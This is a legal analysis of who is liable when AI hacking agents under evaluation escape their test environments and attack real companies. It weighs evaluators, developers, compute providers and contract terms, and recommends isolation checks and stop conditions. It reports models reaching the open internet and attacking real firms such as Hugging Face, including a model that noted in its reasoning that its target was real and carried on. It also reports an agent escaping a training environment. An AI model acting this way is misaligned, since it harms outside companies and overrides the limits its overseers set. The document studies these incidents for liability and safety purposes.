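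The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle than the duty, so a victim with a good argument on duty could still recover little. The woman in *Espinal* had a physical injury, and section 324A of the *Restatement*, which the pool victim would use, is also limited to physical harm. A company whose data a model has copied may have a large bill from investigators but no damage to its computers. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and they disagree about when lost or corrupted data counts as property damage.

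AISI's targets would fail at an earlier point unless they could prove some damage. Government immunity might also protect AISI, as a public body.

### Was the evaluator careless?

A victim has to show that a reasonable evaluator would have foreseen this general kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Irregular normally checks that a fictional target's name does not belong to an existing company or website. This is useful evidence because it suggests that somebody had thought about the risk of confusing the two. Irregular says the check missed the real website in this case because its address was not widely known.

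Foreseeability also depends on when the test took place. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, nine days apart, the risk was "no longer hypothetical". An evaluator could more plausibly claim to be surprised in April than in August. AISI began its tests four days after OpenAI's announcement, with live internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off, so it would have struggled to argue that an injury was unforeseeable.

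Irregular had the most direct control over the environment, since it chose the names, built the mock network and was supposed to isolate it. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the fix was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day. Such an easy fix would help a victim prove negligence, just as the low price of a radio receiver did in the 1932 tugboat case. American courts don't generally admit a later repair as proof of negligence, but they may admit it if the defendant claims the precaution wasn't feasible. Irregular says clients usually get results within 48 to 72 hours. A tight deadline doesn't excuse a careless test, though it may shift some of the blame to a developer that insisted on it.

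Irregular has a better excuse for failing to notice the attacks once they began. It says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs full of hacking that the model was supposed to be doing. Ordinary security software flags nearly all of that permitted hacking too. But Justin Elze, a security executive, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that monitoring the models seemed like a problem to solve before selling testing services. Even 100,000 runs would produce about ten attacks at a rate of one in 10,000. An engineer could probably have discovered that the environment was open without reading any logs, by trying to reach an outside website from inside it before the first run.

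### Was the developer careless too?

A client is not usually liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. Exceptions include inherently dangerous work, and victims would argue that running a skilled hacking model with its filters off qualifies. A client is also liable for its own negligence, which is probably easier to argue.

Anthropic acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have checked the routes to the internet beforehand, watched the logs in real time and reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. Its prompt wrongly told the model that it was offline, and set no limits on where it could search. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and carried on, so anybody reading along could have stopped it. Anthropic says that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".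 A claimant would certainly quote this, but Anthropic was describing a way of learning from mistakes, not conceding liability.

If several developers' models damaged the same company, it may be impossible to tell which model caused which part of the loss. Many courts treat such a loss as indivisible and hold the defendants jointly and severally liable, unless the state has limited that rule. Even if the defendants have indemnified one another, the victim would probably sue the developers as well as Irregular, because the developers have far more money.

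OpenAI had no evaluator to share the blame with for the attack on Hugging Face. Its best defence is that nobody knew about the software flaw its models used to get out, but that does not explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an exploitable environment. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat even unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

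Defendants could also argue that the victims' own security was partly to blame. Hugging Face found two flaws in its software for processing datasets, and Irregular says the web address its tests reached lacked several common protections. In most American states, a company that was 20% to blame for its own $1 million loss would recover at most $800,000.

Delay increases liability only for damage that earlier discovery would have prevented. Stolen passwords stay useful until their owner changes them, so a victim that learned in July of an April break-in may have been exposed for three months longer than necessary. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic told the victims it could reach, a delay that is much easier to defend. Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks, which deprived other developers of a warning, but a company that Google's model had already hacked could claim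 for that silence only if the silence caused it further damage.

### Why computer-crime laws fit badly

Breaking into a company's computers is normally a crime, but the main statutes were written for people who do it deliberately. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the usual hacking offences require that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or intentionally caused damage. The UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised.

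Irregular's engineers intended a model to break into machines that Irregular owned, and didn't know it could reach anyone else's. The model picked out the real targets, but it is not a legal person, so a prosecutor can't charge it. Attributing its aims to its developer would be hard to justify. Anthropic, for example, had told its models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and didn't know this was false. Victims can also sue under the American statute, but they have to prove the same intent.

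The legal position changes once a person knows what is happening. If an engineer sees that a model has entered a real company's database and lets the run continue to find out how far it gets, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knowingly allowed the unauthorised access. This distinction matters for California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, because missing a sign is at most negligence, while ignoring one that somebody had understood could be evidence of knowledge.

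### Due diligence for the next test

The most obvious precaution is to test isolation by trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment. Without that test, a statement in a contract or prompt that the model has no internet access is worth little. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. Irregular also plans to re-check fictional names against real web addresses before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. That is sensible, but a match does little harm if the model cannot reach the real site.

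Lahav and AISI both argue that controlled internet access can make a hacking test more realistic. An evaluator that allows it has to decide which outside services the model may use, tell the model, and block the rest. AISI had listed the mock networks its models could attack but had not explained how they were allowed to use the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause of what happened.

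An evaluator should also keep a record of each run. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, recommends recording the version of the environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, the date, and where the evaluator stored the evidence. It also suggests noting whether several clients shared a system. These records would help an evaluator show that it had taken care, but they would also make it much easier for a victim to prove that it had carelessly left the connection open.

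Stop conditions specify in advance what ends a test, such as contact with an address outside the permitted list. They work best if the system applies them automatically. According to California's complaint, when an agent escaped from a training environment on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

Finally, an evaluator that discovers a fault has to work out whom it affected. If Irregular finds during one client's test in July that an environment has been open since April, another client that used it in May needs to know. *SC Media*'s commentary proposes a contractual right to such notice, and a right to have the evaluator check the client's old runs against the faulty configuration. Outside victims should be told at least as quickly, since they never agreed to take part and may be the only people who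 can fix the vulnerability.

None of these precautions is a settled legal standard yet. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have all publicly promised similar improvements, and a future claimant could cite those promises as evidence of what a reasonable evaluator does.

### Lawsuits, investigations and bills

As of mid-November 2026, no lawsuit against Irregular over its tests appears to have become public, nor does any settlement with a company the tests reached. In August, *The Record* reported that neither Irregular nor its clients had said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action. Victims may have settled privately or decided that their losses were too small to justify a lawsuit.

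California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The suit names no evaluator as a defendant. The state is suing under a ban on unfair or misleading business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. These claims largely avoid the problem of intent, because the state can focus on what OpenAI promised about safety and how it ran its tests. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

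The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, although the court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost the company far more. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October, IAPP reported. Several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The effect on evaluators would depend on how the law was worded. An evaluator that runs a model in a test might count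 as a user, but an accidental break-in might not count as misuse. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue in federal court when an AI product harms them, according to Senate Judiciary Committee materials. However, a court might not consider an unreleased model under test to be a product.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed the Hugging Face attack, would instead allow the Department of Homeland Security to order leading developers to shut down or restrict dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In mid-November Congress was still debating how to regulate AI.

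## When is a compute provider liable for what its customer does?

A company that rents out computers is not usually liable for what its customers do with them. American courts treat it much like a phone company or a hardware shop, which provides an ordinary service that a few customers misuse. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court warned that if any assistance created liability, ordinary merchants could be liable for every misuse of their goods, and people who deliver mail could be liable for what the letters contain. American law also imposes no general duty to rescue, so failing to stop someone else's wrongdoing is not in itself a wrong unless the bystander had a separate duty to act.

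The rule has exceptions, and some of them are more likely to apply to a compute provider than to a hardware shop. Suppose a start-up rents 2,000 chips from a cloud company to run a hacking agent, which it sells to security teams. The agent breaks into a hospital that it was never meant to test, the patient monitors stop working, and a patient dies. The start-up has little money, so the family also sues the cloud company. If the cloud company made a mistake of its own, such as letting a thief take over the start-up's account, the family can sue it for ordinary negligence. Otherwise, they have to show that it did more than keep the machines running.

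### Knowing about a wrong and helping with it

Someone who aids and abets a wrong can be liable for the harm it causes. In *Taamneh*, relatives of a victim of ISIS's 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets a terrorist attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". ISIS had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, the platforms' algorithms had recommended ISIS posts, and Google had allegedly shared advertising revenue with the group.

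Congress told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar's partner. Linda Hamilton kept the books for Bernard Welch, who left home most evenings and came back with antiques and jewellery. Welch killed a man during a break-in. Hamilton wasn't there and apparently knew nothing about the killing, but the court held her liable for it because she had knowingly helped with the burglaries and violence was a foreseeable result.

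The *Halberstam* test has three elements. The person receiving help must commit a wrongful act that injures someone, the helper must be generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or tortious, and the help must be knowing and substantial. The Supreme Court explained that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together. The victim needs stronger proof that the helper meant to take part if the help was slight, but a court can infer that intent more easily if the help was direct and extraordinary.

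The claim against the platforms in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) failed. According to Justia's summary of the case, ISIS got no special treatment, and the plaintiffs identified no duty to cut off customers found to be using the service for illicit ends. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court as "leery" of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance". The law firm Akerman reports that Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects". A case with different facts could therefore have a different outcome.

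In the hospital example, the cloud company could rely on most of this reasoning if it had sold the start-up a standard account online. If it had instead built a dedicated cluster and sent engineers to keep the agent running, it would have given much more help, and the family would need less proof of knowledge. But the family would still have to identify the wrong that the company helped with. The start-up didn't mean to attack the hospital, and knowingly helping with an accident is harder to define than knowingly helping a burglar. The family would probably need evidence that the cloud company knew the start-up was running the agent without proper safeguards. Knowing that it was a hacking agent would not be enough, because testing a client's security is a lawful business.

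The Supreme Court protected service providers more strongly in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox responded with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber with 13 notices risked losing service. But it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

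All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeal courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a party could be liable for infringement it knew about and materially contributed to.

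By that standard the hospital's cloud company would win easily, since general-purpose chips have many lawful uses. But *Cox* is a copyright decision. The family would sue under state tort law, which has its own version of aiding and abetting, and state courts can choose whether to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning.

Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox* is a better guide to such a claim, because it applies general tort principles. She would let courts infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could be liable even without wanting anyone to get hurt. In her view, Cox wasn't liable because a notice identified only an internet connection, so Cox couldn't tell which member of the household had copied the music, or whether a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password had. She compared internet companies that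 resell Cox's service with the distributors in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), where gun makers sold through distributors and couldn't tell which dealers were supplying Mexican cartels.

A compute provider usually knows its large customers much better than Cox knew a household. It has a signed contract, an account manager and a record of every payment. If the police tell it that a particular customer is using a particular cluster to attack hospitals, it can't plead ignorance as Cox successfully did. A provider that sells through resellers is in a position similar to that of the gun makers.

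### When compute comes with more

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Google, a compute provider, failed to get the claims against it dismissed, although compute was only part of the case. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Character's two founders had developed an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, at Google. Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in 2021. In May 2023, Google agreed to supply Character with cloud services, including specialised AI chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Google rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's model.

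In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed two kinds of claim against Google to proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a valid claim.

Garcia claimed that Google was liable as a component maker. Under Florida law, the supplier of a component can be liable if the component is itself defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". The court held that this level of involvement supported her theory that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. It would not have been enough for Google to publish technology that Character Technologies then imitated. The court contrasted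 Google with a car-seat maker in an earlier case, which had designed its seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them.

She also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The court distinguished *Taamneh* because anyone could use Twitter, whereas Google offered these services only to highly sophisticated customers and had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. The court also found it plausible that Google knew the app was defective, because Google's own employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that later evidence could undo this inference, for example by showing that Google believed either company had since fixed the problem. Google denied that it had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part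 of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

Compute providers have some reason to worry about *Garcia*, because they routinely fit their service to the customer. A large training run, for example, needs a particular arrangement of chips and networks. But the tailoring that mattered in *Cox* was tailoring to a wrongful purpose, and a provider can design a cluster around one developer's needs without any such purpose. Both claims against Google would also have been much weaker if it had supplied only compute. Chips that calculate correctly aren't defective, and a provider that had never studied the model would have no internal research about its dangers.

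In another case, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with computing power and invested billions of dollars in it, but the estate's case against Microsoft depends mainly on the allegation that Microsoft approved the release of the GPT-4o model in 2024 although it knew that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If the estate proves this, Microsoft can't defend itself as the supplier of an ordinary service, because it helped decide to release the product.

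| Role | Usual position | What could change it | Allegation in these suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying compute | Not liable for the customer's wrongs | Knowing and substantial help, or a defective service | Google's cloud chips were necessary to Character.AI |
| Investing | Risks only the money invested | Dominating the company and using it for an improper purpose | Google took a convertible note |
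| Designing the model or part of it | Can be liable for defects in its own work | Later changes by others that caused the harm instead | Engineers first built Character.AI's model at Google |
| Deciding on release | Can be liable for its own careless decision | Lack of real power over the release | Microsoft approved GPT-4o |

Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI came about five months after Sewell Setzer died, so the deal cannot have been assistance that caused his death, although a court might treat it as evidence of how close the two companies were.

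### Components and hosts in European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, including software that people use only over the internet. The maker of a component is liable if the component made the product defective and the product's maker had agreed to include it. Components include "related services", digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

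Rented computing could fit that definition. For example, a drug-dosing app might run its model in a rented data centre. If faulty hardware corrupts a calculation and a patient receives an overdose, the patient can argue that the compute provider supplied a defective component. If the hardware works correctly and the model picks the wrong dose, the provider has supplied nothing defective. The provider also has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions.

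According to the directive's preamble, internet access is not a related service, and a cloud company might argue that its service is similar. The comparison is imperfect because the cloud company's machines run the app, while an internet provider only carries data to and from it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't have used it after the OpenAI attack. Individuals can recover for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The directive also lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a compute provider's logs. If the defendant refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective.

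A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, exempts hosts from liability for information their customers store with them. Its preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. A host keeps the exemption if it doesn't actually know about illegal content or activity, or if it acts quickly to remove the material or disable access to it once it knows. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose the exemption if it fails to act when it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

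The exemption does not apply if the customer acts under the host's authority or control, and European courts have refused it to services that play an active part in handling the content. A company that rents out bare machines will probably qualify. A company that serves a model under its own name, and chooses the filters and settings, has a weaker case. The exemption covers only what customers store, so neither company could use it against a claim about its own faulty hardware. A host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable, since the victim still needs a valid claim under national law.

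### What a diligent provider would do

Banks have to find out who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. In 2023 American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the banking rules to cover cloud customers whose computing use passes a set threshold. That scheme and later proposals suggest five steps.

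1. Identify the customer. The provider collects a name, address, contact details and source of payment, and checks that they are genuine. Egan and Heim also want it to confirm that the customer is a legal entity, in case an AI agent tries to rent machines to copy itself.

2. Detect very large training runs. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into a total number of calculations. For example, 40,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, would take about 72 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A developer could evade the check by doing half the work with one provider and half with another, so providers would have to share information.

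3. Keep records. If a model later causes harm, investigators may need to know who trained it, where and when.

4. Report. The provider tells the government about customers who match a high-risk profile, or about training runs above the threshold.

5. Refuse or suspend service. A government can't recall a chip after its export, but a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time. Suspension can also do harm, for example if a hospital depends on the customer's software, and the provider needs a contract that allows it.

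The US Commerce Department put part of this sequence into a draft rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The draft left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models were potentially dangerous, and did not explain how providers should identify them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement. An order from his first term still supported identity checks on foreign customers, but no final rule appears to have followed.

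California's SB 1047 would have also covered domestic customers. It would have applied to operators of large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which generally meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the size and cost of models instead of the risks of how people used them. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, left out the duties for compute providers.

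In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, issued narrower guidance. It warned companies that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips, or computing services that run on them, if they knew the work was for certain prohibited purposes, such as training a model for military intelligence on behalf of a company based in China. The Bureau also listed warning signs and recommended checks on new customers. The guidance explained how the Bureau interpreted binding rules, but did not create a new duty to identify every customer. Under those rules, knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited purpose is highly probable, and the Bureau can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

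Export controls and sanctions on named people and companies are the main American rules now in force. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of chips. Providers currently appear to have no general duty to identify large domestic customers or report their training runs. The EU's AI Act uses a computing threshold to identify the most capable models, but places the resulting duties on the developer. A provider that follows all five steps is therefore doing much of the work voluntarily, and has to consider whether checking could worsen its own legal position.

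### When checks create knowledge

Two banking cases that the court cited in *Garcia* show how investigating a customer could increase a provider's risk of liability. In *Lamm v. State Street* (2014), an appeal court held that disregarding red flags on a customer's account did not by itself mean that a bank knew about a fraud. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), the plaintiff alleged that the bank's own fraud investigator had examined the customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on. The same court held that these and other allegations supported an inference of actual knowledge. The bank that investigated was therefore in a worse position than the one that ignored the red flags. Google's research on LaMDA counted against Google in *Garcia* in the same way.

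Ramakrishnan's concern that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks applies to compute providers as well. An employee of the hospital's cloud company might notice that the start-up's traffic resembles an attack and write a memo about it. If the company suspends the account and turns out to be wrong, the start-up may sue it for breach of contract. If the company waits for more evidence and the patient dies, the family's best evidence will be a memo that would not exist if nobody had been monitoring the traffic.

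Under *Cox*, a provider no longer risks copyright liability by knowing too much about what its customers do, but it also has much less reason to act on what it knows. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new internet connection because another company cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, the shop could sell him one without fear of liability.

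Ignorance is a weaker defence under other rules. In a negligence case, if the provider owed the victim a duty, the court considers what a reasonable provider would have discovered, so the provider gains less from not looking. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that a company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding confirming a fact it believes is highly probable. That rule would apply to a manager who tells staff to stop investigating a suspicious customer. It would probably not apply to a provider that never set up any checks, because such a provider has no specific suspicion to avoid confirming.

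One reply is to give providers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection if they follow set procedures. American copyright law has had one since 1998 for internet companies that adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following it as extra protection. But Justice Sotomayor argued that *Cox* had made the safe harbour obsolete, because companies that face no realistic risk of liability don't need protection from it. The majority replied that Congress had created a defence, and that failing to qualify for it doesn't by itself make a company liable.

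A safe harbour for compute would have the same weakness if courts applied the reasoning of *Cox* to AI. Providers would have little reason to qualify for the protection unless a statute also required the checks or made providers liable for neglecting them.

European law addresses this more directly. Under the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its liability exemption merely because it voluntarily investigates illegal content, in good faith and with care. If it finds something illegal, it still has to act. American law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious-activity reports they send to the government. A similar rule would let the hospital's cloud company report the start-up without fear of being sued for it, but wouldn't settle what the company owed the hospital while it waited for a response.

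As a compromise, a safe harbour could protect a provider that reports a credible warning within a fixed time, say 48 hours, and limits the customer's access while somebody investigates. If a monitoring programme were enough to qualify, a provider could read an alarming memo, do nothing and still be protected. Requiring providers to suspend every suspicious customer immediately would cut off many innocent ones.

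Providers could also restrict their checks to metadata, such as bills and the amount of computing power used, which should be enough to reveal a large training run. Knowing that a customer has used 10²⁶ operations doesn't amount to knowing of any wrongdoing, so it would be of little help to someone suing the provider for aiding and abetting. It is also of limited use for safety, because a dangerous model and a harmless one can take the same amount of computing power to train. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers can't currently verify what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

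### The privacy objections

Cloud companies have deliberately made it difficult for themselves to access customers' data. Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys, so that the provider can't read stored data. Both also offer confidential computing, which processes data in isolated hardware that the operator can't see into. Lu argues that a law forcing providers to get around these protections might violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

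The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it does not apply when a cloud company checks its customers for its own commercial reasons. But if the government orders the checks and the company has no independent purpose for making them, a court may treat the company as a government agent. The customer would then have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. American courts have long held that people give up much of their protection for information they share with a company. Lu accepts that this rule may cover records of how much computing power a customer used, but argues that it does not cover encrypted content, because the customer has taken deliberate steps to keep the provider out. A clause in the terms of service might count as consent to a search, but only if it is specific and clear.

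The 2024 draft rule avoided much of this problem because it covered foreign customers, and people outside the United States with no substantial connection to the country generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment. A similar rule for domestic customers would be easier to challenge, particularly if it covered more than identity and usage.

Lu also argues on First Amendment grounds that computer code is a form of expression, so a law that made providers write decryption tools would compel them to speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone used by a mass shooter. The FBI found another way in and dropped its request before an appeal court could rule. The objection is less persuasive against a duty to hand over existing records. Lu thinks a requirement to report computing use routinely would probably be lawful, but sees more difficulty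 in making a provider give its own opinion on whether a customer's model is dangerous.

She recommends limiting any reporting duty to objective measures, such as the processing power used and the length of a training run. Under that limit, the hospital's cloud company could have told a regulator that the start-up was running 2,000 chips day and night. The company could not have known that the agent was inside a hospital.

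## How do contracts move the loss between the parties?

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a start-up and its cloud company cannot sign away a hospital patient's rights. But they can agree which of them will pay if the patient's family sues, and how much one will owe the other if their own dealings go wrong. As a result, a company that was mostly at fault may pay very little, and one that did nothing wrong may pay for everything.

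### The terms of a cloud contract

Google Cloud's published standard terms of service contain most of the relevant clauses. Suppose the start-up whose agent broke into the hospital had rented its chips on those terms, as they stood in 2025.

The customer would have promised to follow an acceptable-use policy, which forbids violating other people's legal rights, and to avoid "high risk activities", in which the service or its failure could foreseeably kill or seriously injure someone. These promises would not have stopped the agent, but breaking them triggers other clauses.

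One of these is an indemnity, which requires the customer to defend Google and cover its losses if an outsider sues over the customer's application or over a use that broke the rules. If the patient's family sued Google, the start-up would have to pay Google's lawyers and any damages. But the start-up has little money, so Google would recover little from it.

The right to suspend the service gives the provider better protection against a small customer. If Google learns that a customer is violating the acceptable-use policy, it asks the customer to fix the problem and can suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. It can suspend immediately for certain reasons, including a reasonable belief that it needs to protect its own systems or other customers. Because a reasonable belief is enough, the provider hasn't broken the contract if its suspicion turns out to be wrong,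 whereas a clause that required an actual violation would leave it to prove one. The family could cite the clause to show that Google had the power to stop the agent, but the right to suspend doesn't oblige Google to use it.

A warranty is a promise that something is true or will work as described, and a disclaimer is a refusal to make such a promise. Google disclaims any warranty that its service will be free of errors or interruptions, or will suit a customer's particular purpose. If the service is down for longer than Google's contract allows, the customer usually gets a credit on its bill.

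A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. Google's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and neither side owes the other for lost profits. A start-up that paid Google $3 million in that period and lost $40 million through Google's mistake could recover at most $3 million.

The exceptions to a cap can matter more than the cap. The exceptions to Google's cap include fraud, unpaid bills and indemnities. The start-up's promise to cover the family's claim is an indemnity, so it has no upper limit. Google also indemnifies its customers, but mainly against claims that its technology infringes intellectual property, which would not help the start-up here.

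Large customers negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in its 2025 filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI had committed to pay it up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030 under a master services agreement, or roughly $2 billion a year. If that agreement capped liability at 12 months' fees, OpenAI could recover up to about $2 billion, while a hobbyist spending $50 a month could recover up to $600 under the same formula. SEC rules let a company black out parts of a filed contract that are not material and that it normally keeps private, so a filed compute agreement may not show all the terms.

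### Extra clauses for a test

In a testing contract, small differences in a warranty can decide who pays. If a supplier promises that its test environment has no route to the internet, the developer can win by proving that one connection was open. If the supplier promises only to take reasonable care to isolate the environment, the developer must also prove carelessness, much as it would in a negligence claim.

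A developer can use either promise only if it finds out about the fault. The SC Media commentary proposes that contracts require a notice to past clients listing the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any traffic to outside networks, and the evidence still missing. With that information, a developer could claim against the supplier before the legal deadline.

Evaluators need warranties from developers too. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had published earlier and got something important wrong, a warranty that the records were complete would have let them claim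 against OpenAI for any resulting loss.

Confidentiality is probably the evaluator's biggest risk under its own contract. Companies often exclude leaks from a liability cap, so an evaluator that earns $600,000 and has its liability capped at that amount could still owe $50 million if it leaks a training method worth that much. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information.

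A party that is responsible for its subcontractors' work can owe more for their mistakes than it can recover from them. Google's terms keep it liable to the customer for any work it subcontracts, and a developer might want the same promise from an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator agrees and caps its liability to the developer at $2 million, but the company that builds its test environment has capped its own liability to the evaluator at $200,000. If that company mistakenly leaves a connection open and the developer loses $2 million, the evaluator owes the developer the full amount, can recover only $200,000, and bears the other $1.8 million itself.

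### Who pays for a $200 million loss?

Suppose a developer runs a model on rented machines, and the model takes over the controls of a steelworks and lets molten metal solidify in the furnaces. The owner, who has never dealt with any of the companies, loses $200 million. A court finds the developer 60% at fault for weak safeguards, the evaluator 30% for a careless test, and the compute provider 10% for continuing to run the model after a warning. Their shares are $120 million, $60 million and $20 million, but the evaluator has only $10 million.

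If each party owes only its own share (several liability), the owner collects $150 million and bears the other $50 million. Under joint and several liability, the owner collects all $200 million, probably from the developer. The developer could then recover $20 million from the compute provider and the evaluator's only $10 million, so the developer would bear $170 million. Some states divide an insolvent party's missing share among the others in proportion to their fault, which would add about $7 million to the compute provider's share.

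If the developer is also insolvent and pays nothing, the owner collects $10 million from the evaluator and $190 million from the compute provider, more than nine times the provider's share. Under several liability, the owner would collect only $30 million.

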